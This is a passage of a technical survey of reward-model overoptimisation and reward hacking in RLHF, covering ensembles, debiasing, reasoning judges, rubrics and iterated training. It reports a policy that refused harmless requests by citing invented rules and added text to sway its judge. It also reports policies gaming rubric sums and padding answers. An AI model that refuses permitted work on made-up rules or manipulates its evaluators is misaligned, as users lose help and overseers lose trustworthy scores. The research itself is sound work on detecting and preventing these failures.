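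An ensemble cannot correct errors that all its models share. Each model's score can be written as U + b + eᵢ, where U is the true utility, b is the shared error and eᵢ is model i's own error. Averaging k models gives U + b plus the average of the individual errors. If those errors are independent and equally large, averaging five models shrinks their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but leaves b unchanged. The shared error also cancels out of the difference between any two models' scores, so the disagreement penalty does not depend on b.

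*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean converges to the best policy for the models' average reward. This is also the best policy for the gold reward if the models' errors average out, but if the models share a bias, the policy converges to whatever that bias favours.

Shared errors are likely because the models in an ensemble learn from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. If every model has learned that somewhat longer summaries are better, they will all overrate the very long ones that reinforcement learning produces. Developers can also combine reward models from successive rounds of RLHF, or use disagreement between models to search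 for attacks, but a shared error causes no disagreement in those cases either.

Running five reward models takes a lot of computation. In WARM (weight averaged reward models), Alexandre Ramé and colleagues (2024) average the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one, which takes no more computation to run than an ordinary reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, credit WARM with scoring unfamiliar responses better and reducing reward hacking. But the merged model gives only one score, so developers cannot penalise disagreement between models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that weight averaging has been used only on reward models that share a pretraining run, which are the least varied kind. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) lists WARM among several ensemble methods that slow reward hacking but do not prevent it.

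### Removing a bias that developers can name

If every reward model learns the same bias, developers can try to train it out. Chen and colleagues do this for length. Their reward model has two output layers, or *heads*, on one shared language model. One head produces a quality score and the other a length score, and the model learns to predict people's choices from their sum. An extra training term pushes the quality score's correlation with the number of tokens towards zero and the length score's towards one. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that the heads rely on different features. The developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning.

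The quality head was trained on 22,065 human comparisons. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.01 with response length, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%. GPT-4 rated policies trained with the quality head above policies trained with ordinary reward models that wrote responses of similar length, even when the ordinary training also used a length penalty and a cap on rewards. Eight students who compared responses of similar average length also preferred the new policies.

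The quality head still favoured longer responses, however. When people had preferred the shorter of two responses, it agreed with them 45.4% of the time, more often than an ordinary reward model (39.3%) but less often than guessing would (50%). This may be because the training term measures correlation across responses to many prompts at once, and that correlation can be near zero even when the quality head prefers longer answers to the same prompt.

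Lamparth and colleagues found a clear case of this when they retested another published correction, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter responses, and for three of these the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five corrected models favoured longer responses, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of them.

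Other biases are harder to measure than length. *HARVE* (2026) handles them by editing a finished reward model. The model computes its score by multiplying an internal representation of the response by a vector of weights. Developers supply pairs that match a good response with one that exploits the reward model. The method uses the differences within these pairs to find the directions in the representation associated with the exploit, then removes the part of the weight vector that lies along them. This needs only a small set of pairs and no retraining. It made eight reward models more robust and preserved their general ability. But somebody has to find the exploit first, and the accompanying benchmark of 1,203 pairs covers 13 patterns that were already known.

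### Removing biases without naming them

*InfoRM* (2024) uses an *information bottleneck* to try to filter out irrelevant features of any kind. One part of the reward model compresses each response into a short internal code, and another part computes the score from the code alone. Training favours codes that help predict people's choices and penalises any other information they retain about the response. An extended version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), adds a way to detect exploitation. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had codes far from those of the reference policy's responses, while normal responses from the trained policy did not. Developers can therefore watch for outliers during training without knowing what form the exploit will take.

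The bottleneck can remove only information that doesn't predict people's choices. In Chen and colleagues' test data, the preferred response was the longer one 66% of the time, so length does predict them. A reward model that discarded all information about length would fit the data worse, so the training objective favors keeping some.

If 80% of preferred responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens and ignoring the prompt. When quality and length always go together, no amount of ordinary training data can show which of them caused people's choices. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding comparisons that use responses borrowed from other prompts. It labels a response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and labels two borrowed responses as a tie. A question about tax might thus come with a long, well-formatted recipe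 and a short note on gardening, and the reward model has to learn that neither is better. With four borrowed responses for each prompt, one human comparison yields fourteen more, eight with a winner and six ties.

The method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained on preferences from the new reward model won 52.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained on preferences from the ordinary reward model. Liu and colleagues trained these policies with DPO, so the results don't show what would happen under long reinforcement learning.

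They also claim that the added examples remove the influence of every feature that does not depend on the prompt, including features nobody has noticed. This seems too strong. The added comparisons always include at least one irrelevant response, so only the original human labels show how to choose between two relevant ones. A reward model could reward length only when a response is relevant and still fit all the data.

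### Bayesian non-negative reward models

A more recent design changes how the reward model computes its score. An ordinary reward model adds up thousands of internal features with positive or negative weights, so a useful feature and a misleading one can become hard to separate. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the score as

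r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ measures how strongly one of about a thousand factors is present in the response, and each Φ sets how much that factor counts in every response. None of these values can be negative, so factors cannot cancel out. The model is *Bayesian* because it learns a probability distribution for each value instead of a single number. Training penalises distributions that differ from a starting assumption favouring small values, so a factor gets a substantial weight only if it helps to explain people's choices. In about a quarter of test comparisons, weights near zero suppressed factors that would have favoured the wrong response. The design adds 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while a five-member ensemble multiplies it by five.

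Duan and colleagues tested for length bias on comparisons in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 with an ordinary reward model to 0.123 with the new one, although its training did not single out length as a bias. Accuracy on these comparisons rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, so the new model still chose the worse response almost two times out of three. As with the two-headed model, a low correlation with length did not mean that the reward model had stopped making this mistake.

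The most direct evidence on overoptimisation comes from a best-of-n experiment. As KL divergence grew, the responses selected with the ordinary reward model kept scoring higher on that model but earned less gold reward. The responses selected with the new reward model stayed in line with the gold reward.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is much weaker. Duan and colleagues report that training against their reward model raised one policy's average on eight benchmarks from 62.8% to 75.0%, and another's from 55.7% to 62.3%. But the individual scores they list for the starting policies average 67.5% and 62.1%. On those figures, the first policy gained about 7.5 points, nearly all on a trivia test and a reading test, and the second gained almost nothing. These benchmarks also measure knowledge and skill, which may change for reasons unrelated to exploitation. Two human experts compared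 50 pairs of responses and preferred the first policy to its starting point 51% of the time and the starting point 31% of the time. This suggests that the training helped, but not whether the policy exploited the new reward model less than it would have exploited an ordinary one, because the comparison didn't include a policy trained against an ordinary one.

### Whether any design abolishes the peak

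The two-headed model and *HARVE* require developers to know the bias in advance, because the first needs a measurement of it and the second needs examples. The other designs don't require this, but each works only on certain kinds of error. Ensembles help when their members make different errors, the information bottleneck when the misleading feature doesn't predict people's choices, and borrowed responses when the feature is unrelated to the prompt. Bayesian non-negative models help when the misleading factors explain too little of the data to receive a large weight. None of these designs stops a reward model from favoring agreement with the user's stated opinion, because many people like such agreement, it depends on the prompt, and every reward model trained on people's choices can learn it.

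None of these experiments shows that a design has eliminated the peak in gold reward. If a curve does not turn down, its peak may lie beyond the range tested. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs stopped at 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. Under the 2022 law for best-of-n, cutting β by just under a third would move a peak from 4 nats to beyond 8.4, so the runs would show no decline. Reinforcement learning moves policies much further, and there gold reward did decline, both for Coste and colleagues' ensembles without a KL penalty and for the smallest of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles with separate pretraining. Duan and colleagues found a curve that does not turn down only with best-of-n.

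A delayed peak is still valuable if the repair has not opened an easier exploit elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues looked for evidence of such side effects in 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, including two that failed when the team retested them. Twelve others showed that the policy had improved but did not report whether other biases had grown. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on true reward in a trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different policies against every repaired reward model, and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. One policy is too few because the outcome depends on where the policy starts. In a mathematical example, they apply the same repair to the same reward model and change only the reference policy. Depending on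 that choice, the repair succeeds cleanly, succeeds but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another, or removes something that people wanted.

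## Reward models that reason before they score

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, and it uses the same amount of computation on a subtle proof as on small talk of the same length. A judge model generates text, so it can write out its reasoning before it scores a response or chooses between two, and it can write more when a case is hard.

A problem in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) illustrates what reasoning might add. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A small policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters, which had to answer yes or no immediately, accepted the solution. If it had written out the sum, it might well have caught the mistake.

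Researchers had several reasons to expect that judges would be harder to exploit. Judging a good answer is often easier than producing one, a difference that *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) calls the generation-verification gap. A judge that checks claims should also depend less on surface features such as length. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that in tests, judges typically outperform scalar reward models built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially at picking the best of several answers, though they take longer to run. But these tests use fixed sets of responses, with no policy being trained to raise its score.

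### What happened when policies trained against reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as their gold judge. It gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9. They used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

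The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores (*distillation*). They then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is their own. This stage mainly taught them to finish their verdicts in the right format. Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, then trained against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. A full run took about 120 hours on four machines with eight GPUs each, and a reasoning judge needed another four machines.

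Policies trained against non-reasoning judges showed the familiar overoptimisation. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak gold score, but neither a KL penalty nor even the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the decline.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the score still fell, though less severely. From the curves alone, the larger reasoning judges seem to have eliminated overoptimisation.

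Liu and colleagues found that the policies earned their high gold scores through an exploit. Across the 100 examples they inspected, the Llama policy consistently declined harmless requests, justified this with rules that did not exist, and added text that influenced the judge's verdict. In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success, and the policy refused, citing an invented rule. The gold judge treated the rule as real, reasoned from it that refusing was correct, and gave the response 9 out of 9.

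The gold judge's developers had trained it to resist manipulation, and its instructions already warned against it. The judge still failed to detect the exploit when Liu and colleagues added warnings about this particular pattern. The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses. The Llama policy beat the baseline in about 90% of creative writing comparisons, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39% on difficult technical and practical prompts, but a version trained against a judge that compared pairs reached 86%, almost level with o3. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on the benchmark. Still, a policy with 8 billion parameters, trained against a judge half its size, had learned an exploit that worked on much larger models it had never trained against.

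The rise in gold score depended on how Liu and colleagues trained the judge. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
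| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but only training against the distilled one produced policies with high gold scores. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to more severe exploitation than one that wrote about 200, and the judge that wrote about 980 gave the best results.

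A likely explanation is that distillation copied the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited one of these errors in the small judge would also score well with the gold judge. If so, reasoning changed which errors the policy exploited, and the gold judge could no longer reveal them because it shared them. The slow first 700 steps suggest that this exploit took a lot of optimisation to find, but nobody measured whether people would have liked the responses any better during those steps.

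### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

Seven months later, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that reasoning usually made judges worse at training policies. Their gold judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had learned to predict which of two short stories on Reddit got more votes. It answered without reasoning and was right 79% of the time. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its choices. Some of these judges answered directly, and others reasoned first. The policy then wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge picked the better one, and the policy learned from that choice through DPO.

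The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size when tested on stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the answer-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to win about two out of three head-to-head contests. Policies trained against answer-only judges also dropped less from peak to final rating, by 60 points compared with 130 for those trained against reasoning judges. In three of the eight matched comparisons, including the one that favoured the reasoning judge, the difference in peaks was within the margin of error.

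Size helped more consistently than reasoning did. Across 16 runs, doubling the judge's parameters was associated with a gain of about 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. A 4-billion-parameter policy did best with the largest answer-only judge, which was more than three times the policy's size. Gains were less regular with reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

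Larger policies reached their peak sooner when they trained against a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and the 4-billion-parameter one after about 320. The two smaller policies were still near their best when training ended, around step 460. In the 2022 experiments, policy size had almost no effect on where the peak fell, but those experiments measured distance in KL divergence rather than training steps, and a larger policy may move further with each step.

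Even among versions of the same judge, higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. One possible reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while some mistakes change the policy more than others. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore train different policies if they misjudge different pairs.

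The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, an approach that had also failed for Liu and colleagues. In both studies, the best judges were those that worked most like the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did best. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered directly, as did their most successful judges. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that preferences shared with the gold judge could explain part of this advantage.

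Two other results from the story experiment support this doubt. A larger judge with different instructions preferred the stories from answer-only training in only 42 of 80 comparisons. At the peak of one policy trained against an answer-only judge, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Neither study therefore shows whether reasoning gives a policy a better reward by human standards.

### Replacing the score with a check

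For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by not using a learned reward. A program can compare the policy's answer to a maths problem with a known answer, or run the policy's code on *unit tests*, which check whether it gives the right output for chosen inputs.

Wang's experiment compares rewards from a judge model with rewards from a check against the known answer. Policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on school maths problems against judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points, although the judges accepted more and more answers. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 62% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting all of them, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 2%. More accurate judges were fooled less. When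 Wang replaced the judge with the check and changed nothing else in the training, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain, so an exact reward was not always enough in such short runs.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek relied on checks rather than learned reward models to train its models on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that policies exploited learned reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. The first of these models, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps on rewards for correct answers and the required format, and its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

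DeepSeek still needed learned rewards to make the final R1 model helpful and harmless. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

Adding a check to a learned reward does not always stop policies from exploiting it. *Process reward models* score each step of a solution, which gives the policy more feedback than scoring only the final answer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), every policy trained with a conventional process reward model exploited it, even when the reward also included a check of the answer. Some policies trained with a newer kind of process reward model learned to begin a correct derivation, which scored well, and never finish it.

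Coding agents can pass tests without solving the task, and a check of the final answer cannot distinguish a derivation from a lucky guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training on final answers encourages models to guess an answer and then verify it instead of deriving it, since both earn the same reward. This still needs to be tested in a controlled training experiment.

### Breaking quality into a checklist

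*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that programs cannot verify correctness for the vast majority of real-world tasks. Developers have tried to extend the idea of a check to these tasks with *rubrics*, lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

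reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion i holds and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is negative if criterion i describes something a response should avoid.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy can exploit this sum. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the correct dose and 2 points each for naming side effects, suggesting a doctor's visit and using clear headings. An answer that gives the wrong dose but meets the three easier criteria scores 6/11, while one that gives only the correct dose scores 5/11.

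Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and asked three frontier models to check them. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, most often giving credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion.

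A stronger judge therefore reduced the first kind of exploitation considerably, but it could not correct a faulty rubric. When the three frontier models graded with the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content is to blame. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should contain. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out.

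As with the story judges, agreement with a trusted reference only partly predicts how well a rubric judge will train a policy. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt et al., 2026) compared judges on medical, legal and financial tasks. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B had nearly the same agreement score, about 0.76 out of 1. Gemma trained one of the best policies, but policies trained with Qwen ended up below their starting point. Very low agreement was still a useful warning sign. Among the judges compared, some inexpensive ones worked nearly as well as the best.

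Several methods try to fix the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty criteria before training begins, and describes another method that drops a random selection of criteria at every step so that the rubric is never quite the same twice. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can verify from those that need judgement. Motwani and colleagues change the rubric during training because policies overfit to a fixed one. People preferred their trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than a judge's score, though it doesn't show how much exploitation remained.

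Rubrics leave less to a learned reward, but a language model still decides whether a response meets each criterion. They suit questions in medicine, law or science, where experts can name much of what a good answer needs. They help less with tone, tact, humour or the quality of a story, where people often know what they like but cannot list the reasons. DeepSeek reports that it could not build a dependable reward for some tasks, such as writing. For these, it had people create examples for the model to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

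## Collecting new preferences after each round of training

Before each new round of training, iterated RLHF collects comparisons of the current policy's responses and adds them to the reward model's data. Ensembles, bias corrections and reasoning judges do not supply these comparisons.

In the earlier example, the reward model adds a point for every hundred words and the policy learns to write 600-word answers. When people compare those with 300-word answers to the same questions, they mostly choose the shorter ones, so the retrained reward model can no longer fit the data by rewarding length without limit. No number of labels on ordinary answers would have revealed this error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that even with unlimited data, standard RLHF may not reach the best policy, because the policy's responses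 grow less like the ones the reward model learned from.

### How developers came to work in rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced this practice under the name "iterated online RLHF". Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data. Policies trained to raise the score produce such responses, so they used their best policies to collect the next comparisons.

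To check that the benefit did not come simply from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings, each using a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model's comparisons were mostly of responses from models that had not been through RLHF. The second's were an even mixture of those comparisons, comparisons of best-of-n responses and comparisons of responses from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, which is good evidence that labels on current outputs are more useful than the same number of labels on old ones. However, the crowdworkers' ratings of the improved policies still did not match the reward model's predictions.

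According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected comparisons of its latest chat model's responses before each new round of RLHF, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike its training examples. Annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, eventually more than 1.4 million in total, and the team trained five successive RLHF versions.

The third version learned only from responses that the second had produced, and it unexpectedly became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by adding the best responses from all the earlier versions to the training data.

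The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one such process, which produced 15 generations of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team sampled recent conversations, had annotators rank alternative responses by how engaging they were, and retrained the reward models. It kept each update small to avoid overfitting. It also filtered out comparisons in which the responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models would not learn to judge responses by those features.

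Nie and colleagues tested eight models on the public after launch in week-long trials, and seven increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The trials measured user behavior rather than a reward model's predictions, so the policies had not merely exploited the reward model. But engagement is also a proxy, because a character can hold people's attention without doing them any good.

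### What the 2022 law predicts for k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to predict how much several rounds should help. For a single round, the law gives a gain of d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds and retrain the reward model between them. Each round covers d/k and gains

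(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Multiplying by k rounds, and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k, gives the total:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The result assumes that α and β stay constant, so that each retraining puts the policy at the start of an equally good curve. It also assumes that distances add, so that two rounds of distance 2 take the policy to distance 4. In KL divergence, two rounds of 4 nats then make 16 nats, not 8. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL divergence grew during their own runs. It seems less safe when retraining succeeds, because a policy that unlearns its padding may move back towards the reference policy.

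At a fixed total distance d, using k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the gain, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5 used earlier, a single round peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36 standard deviations. Covering that distance in two rounds adds 0.94, raising the gain to 2.30. Going from 8 rounds to 16 also adds 0.94, but requires eight more rounds of labelling and training instead of one.

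The outlook is much better if developers stop each round at its own peak instead of fixing the total distance. Each round then adds β · exp(α/β − 1), so the total gain grows in proportion to k. With the same invented values, four rounds produce a gain of 5.4 standard deviations and take the policy 118 nats from its starting point. On this reading, a developer who always stops in time can keep improving the policy at a steady rate as long as new labels are available.

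Neither pattern can continue forever. Steady growth must end if there is a best possible response. At a fixed distance, the formula implies that an unlimited number of tiny rounds would produce an unlimited gain, which is absurd. Gao and colleagues expect their law to break down below some minimum distance, which would limit the number of useful rounds, but they did not determine that minimum.

The added term contains β but not α, so repeated rounds do not reduce the failures that α captures. This makes sense if α mostly reflects noise, because an annotator who chooses almost at random between two similar answers will do so in the tenth round as well as in the first. New rounds do not help with consistently mistaken labels either.

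### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

Gao and colleagues left these assumptions for others to test. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with instructions from AlpacaFarm. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In every round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new reward model trained on the labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

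Developers who train in rounds have to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues compared the options for the data, the reward model and the policy.

| What carries over | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything pooled | Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
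| Reward model | Latest only; average of all scores; lowest score; averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; averaging scores or taking the lowest helped much more at 160 million |
| Starting policy | Reference policy; latest policy; a point between earlier policies | The reference policy was the most reliable start |

In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the reference policy. When the policy restarted from the reference policy each round, the gold reward stayed positive at such distances in the fourth round, however the data were combined. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed from round to round.

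For most methods, the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from the reference policy.

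Part of the improvement probably came from having more data. The fourth reward model trained on 4,000 pooled comparisons, while the first had only 1,000, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Progress may also have slowed because the gain from data grows roughly with its logarithm, and the second round doubled the data while the fourth increased it by only a third. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did far better than the first one, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation.

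With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores from all rounds was no better than using the latest model alone, but with the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round. The reward models in these ensembles had learned from different policies' responses, so they were more likely than the members of an ordinary ensemble to score an exploit differently. Ensembling requires less reward model training than pooling, but every reward model has to run during policy training.

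The choice of starting policy mattered most when the previous round had ended in overoptimisation. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy giving nearly the same response every time after long optimisation, so that it rarely produces a better one for the reward model to reinforce. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

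These failures cast doubt on the assumption that the coefficients α and β are the same in every round. If they were, training against a new reward model would raise the gold reward again, fastest at the start, even for a badly overoptimised policy. The runs that continued from the latest policy should therefore have recovered, at least for a while. How much a round can achieve evidently depends on the state of the policy after the previous one.

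The runs that restarted from the reference policy don't fit the formula either, because each round began at zero and their distances never accumulated. They improved because each new reward model had more and better-placed data, which would appear in the law as a falling β. Restarting therefore gives up the steady growth that the formula predicts for developers who stop each round at its peak, but it prevents damage from one round from carrying over to the next.

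Wolf and colleagues also considered whether the rounds must eventually settle. A theorem on models that change the data they are later trained on guarantees this under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change to the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, since a slight change in scores can favour a quite different policy. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the rounds will settle, though they may in practice.

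### When new labels fail to correct the exploit

Preference labels on the current policy's responses reveal an exploit only if people compare responses that use it with responses that don't. Once a policy pads every answer, both answers in each new comparison are padded, so people's choices can't show whether they prefer answers without padding.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor response that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. The word itself did not improve a response's ranking, but in 41% of the resulting pairs only the preferred response contained it, while in 0.1% only the rejected response did. The reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality.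 During reinforcement learning, the share of responses containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds, each time adding comparisons of the best policy's responses to 2,560 new prompts and restarting from the initial model. The word spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, but more slowly in the fourth. Retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth. By then, response quality was also improving more slowly.

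The delay occurred because the best policy of each early round used the word almost everywhere, so both responses in most of the new pairs contained it. Those pairs gave the reward model no evidence that the word was worthless and only diluted the older pairs that had linked it to quality. Hahm and colleagues created that link on purpose, and it is not yet known whether such links arise in ordinary training. But the new pairs would have the same weakness however the link arose.

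Mixing the sources of the responses should help, because a response that exploits the reward model is then more likely to be compared with one that doesn't. Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF would make their policies' responses too alike, so they collected comparisons from several stages of training and several rounds at once. Meta drew the two responses in each comparison from different versions of its model.

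Another problem is that ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's responses determine what the reward model learns next. Gauthier and colleagues show that a policy trained this way can lead the reward model to reinforce its own errors, which they call alignment collapse. They observed this in a simulation where the reward model learned from only the 50 most recent samples. That setup resembles training on the latest data alone, the weakest of the three data strategies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

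Their remedy is to adjust each response's score by an estimate of how retraining on that response would change it. In the simplest setting, the adjustment is proportional to

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where r − U is the reward model's error and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score responds to a change in the reward model's parameters. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it. Since nobody knows the true utility U, the practical version estimates the error from how the scores changed when the reward model was last updated. A response whose score has just fallen was probably overrated, and may still be.

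Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a policy with 1 billion parameters, using a language model to supply the preferences. They compared the results with standard iterated RLHF on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the adjustment could use the true preferences, the resulting policy won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The practical version, which estimates the errors from successive reward models, won only 55%, and nearly half of all its comparisons were ties. Most of the benefit was therefore lost when the errors had to be estimated.

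### What labels cost and how to need fewer

Each round needs new labels, which are slow to produce. The comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 averaged about 800 tokens and nearly four turns of conversation, and annotators also had to write the prompts.

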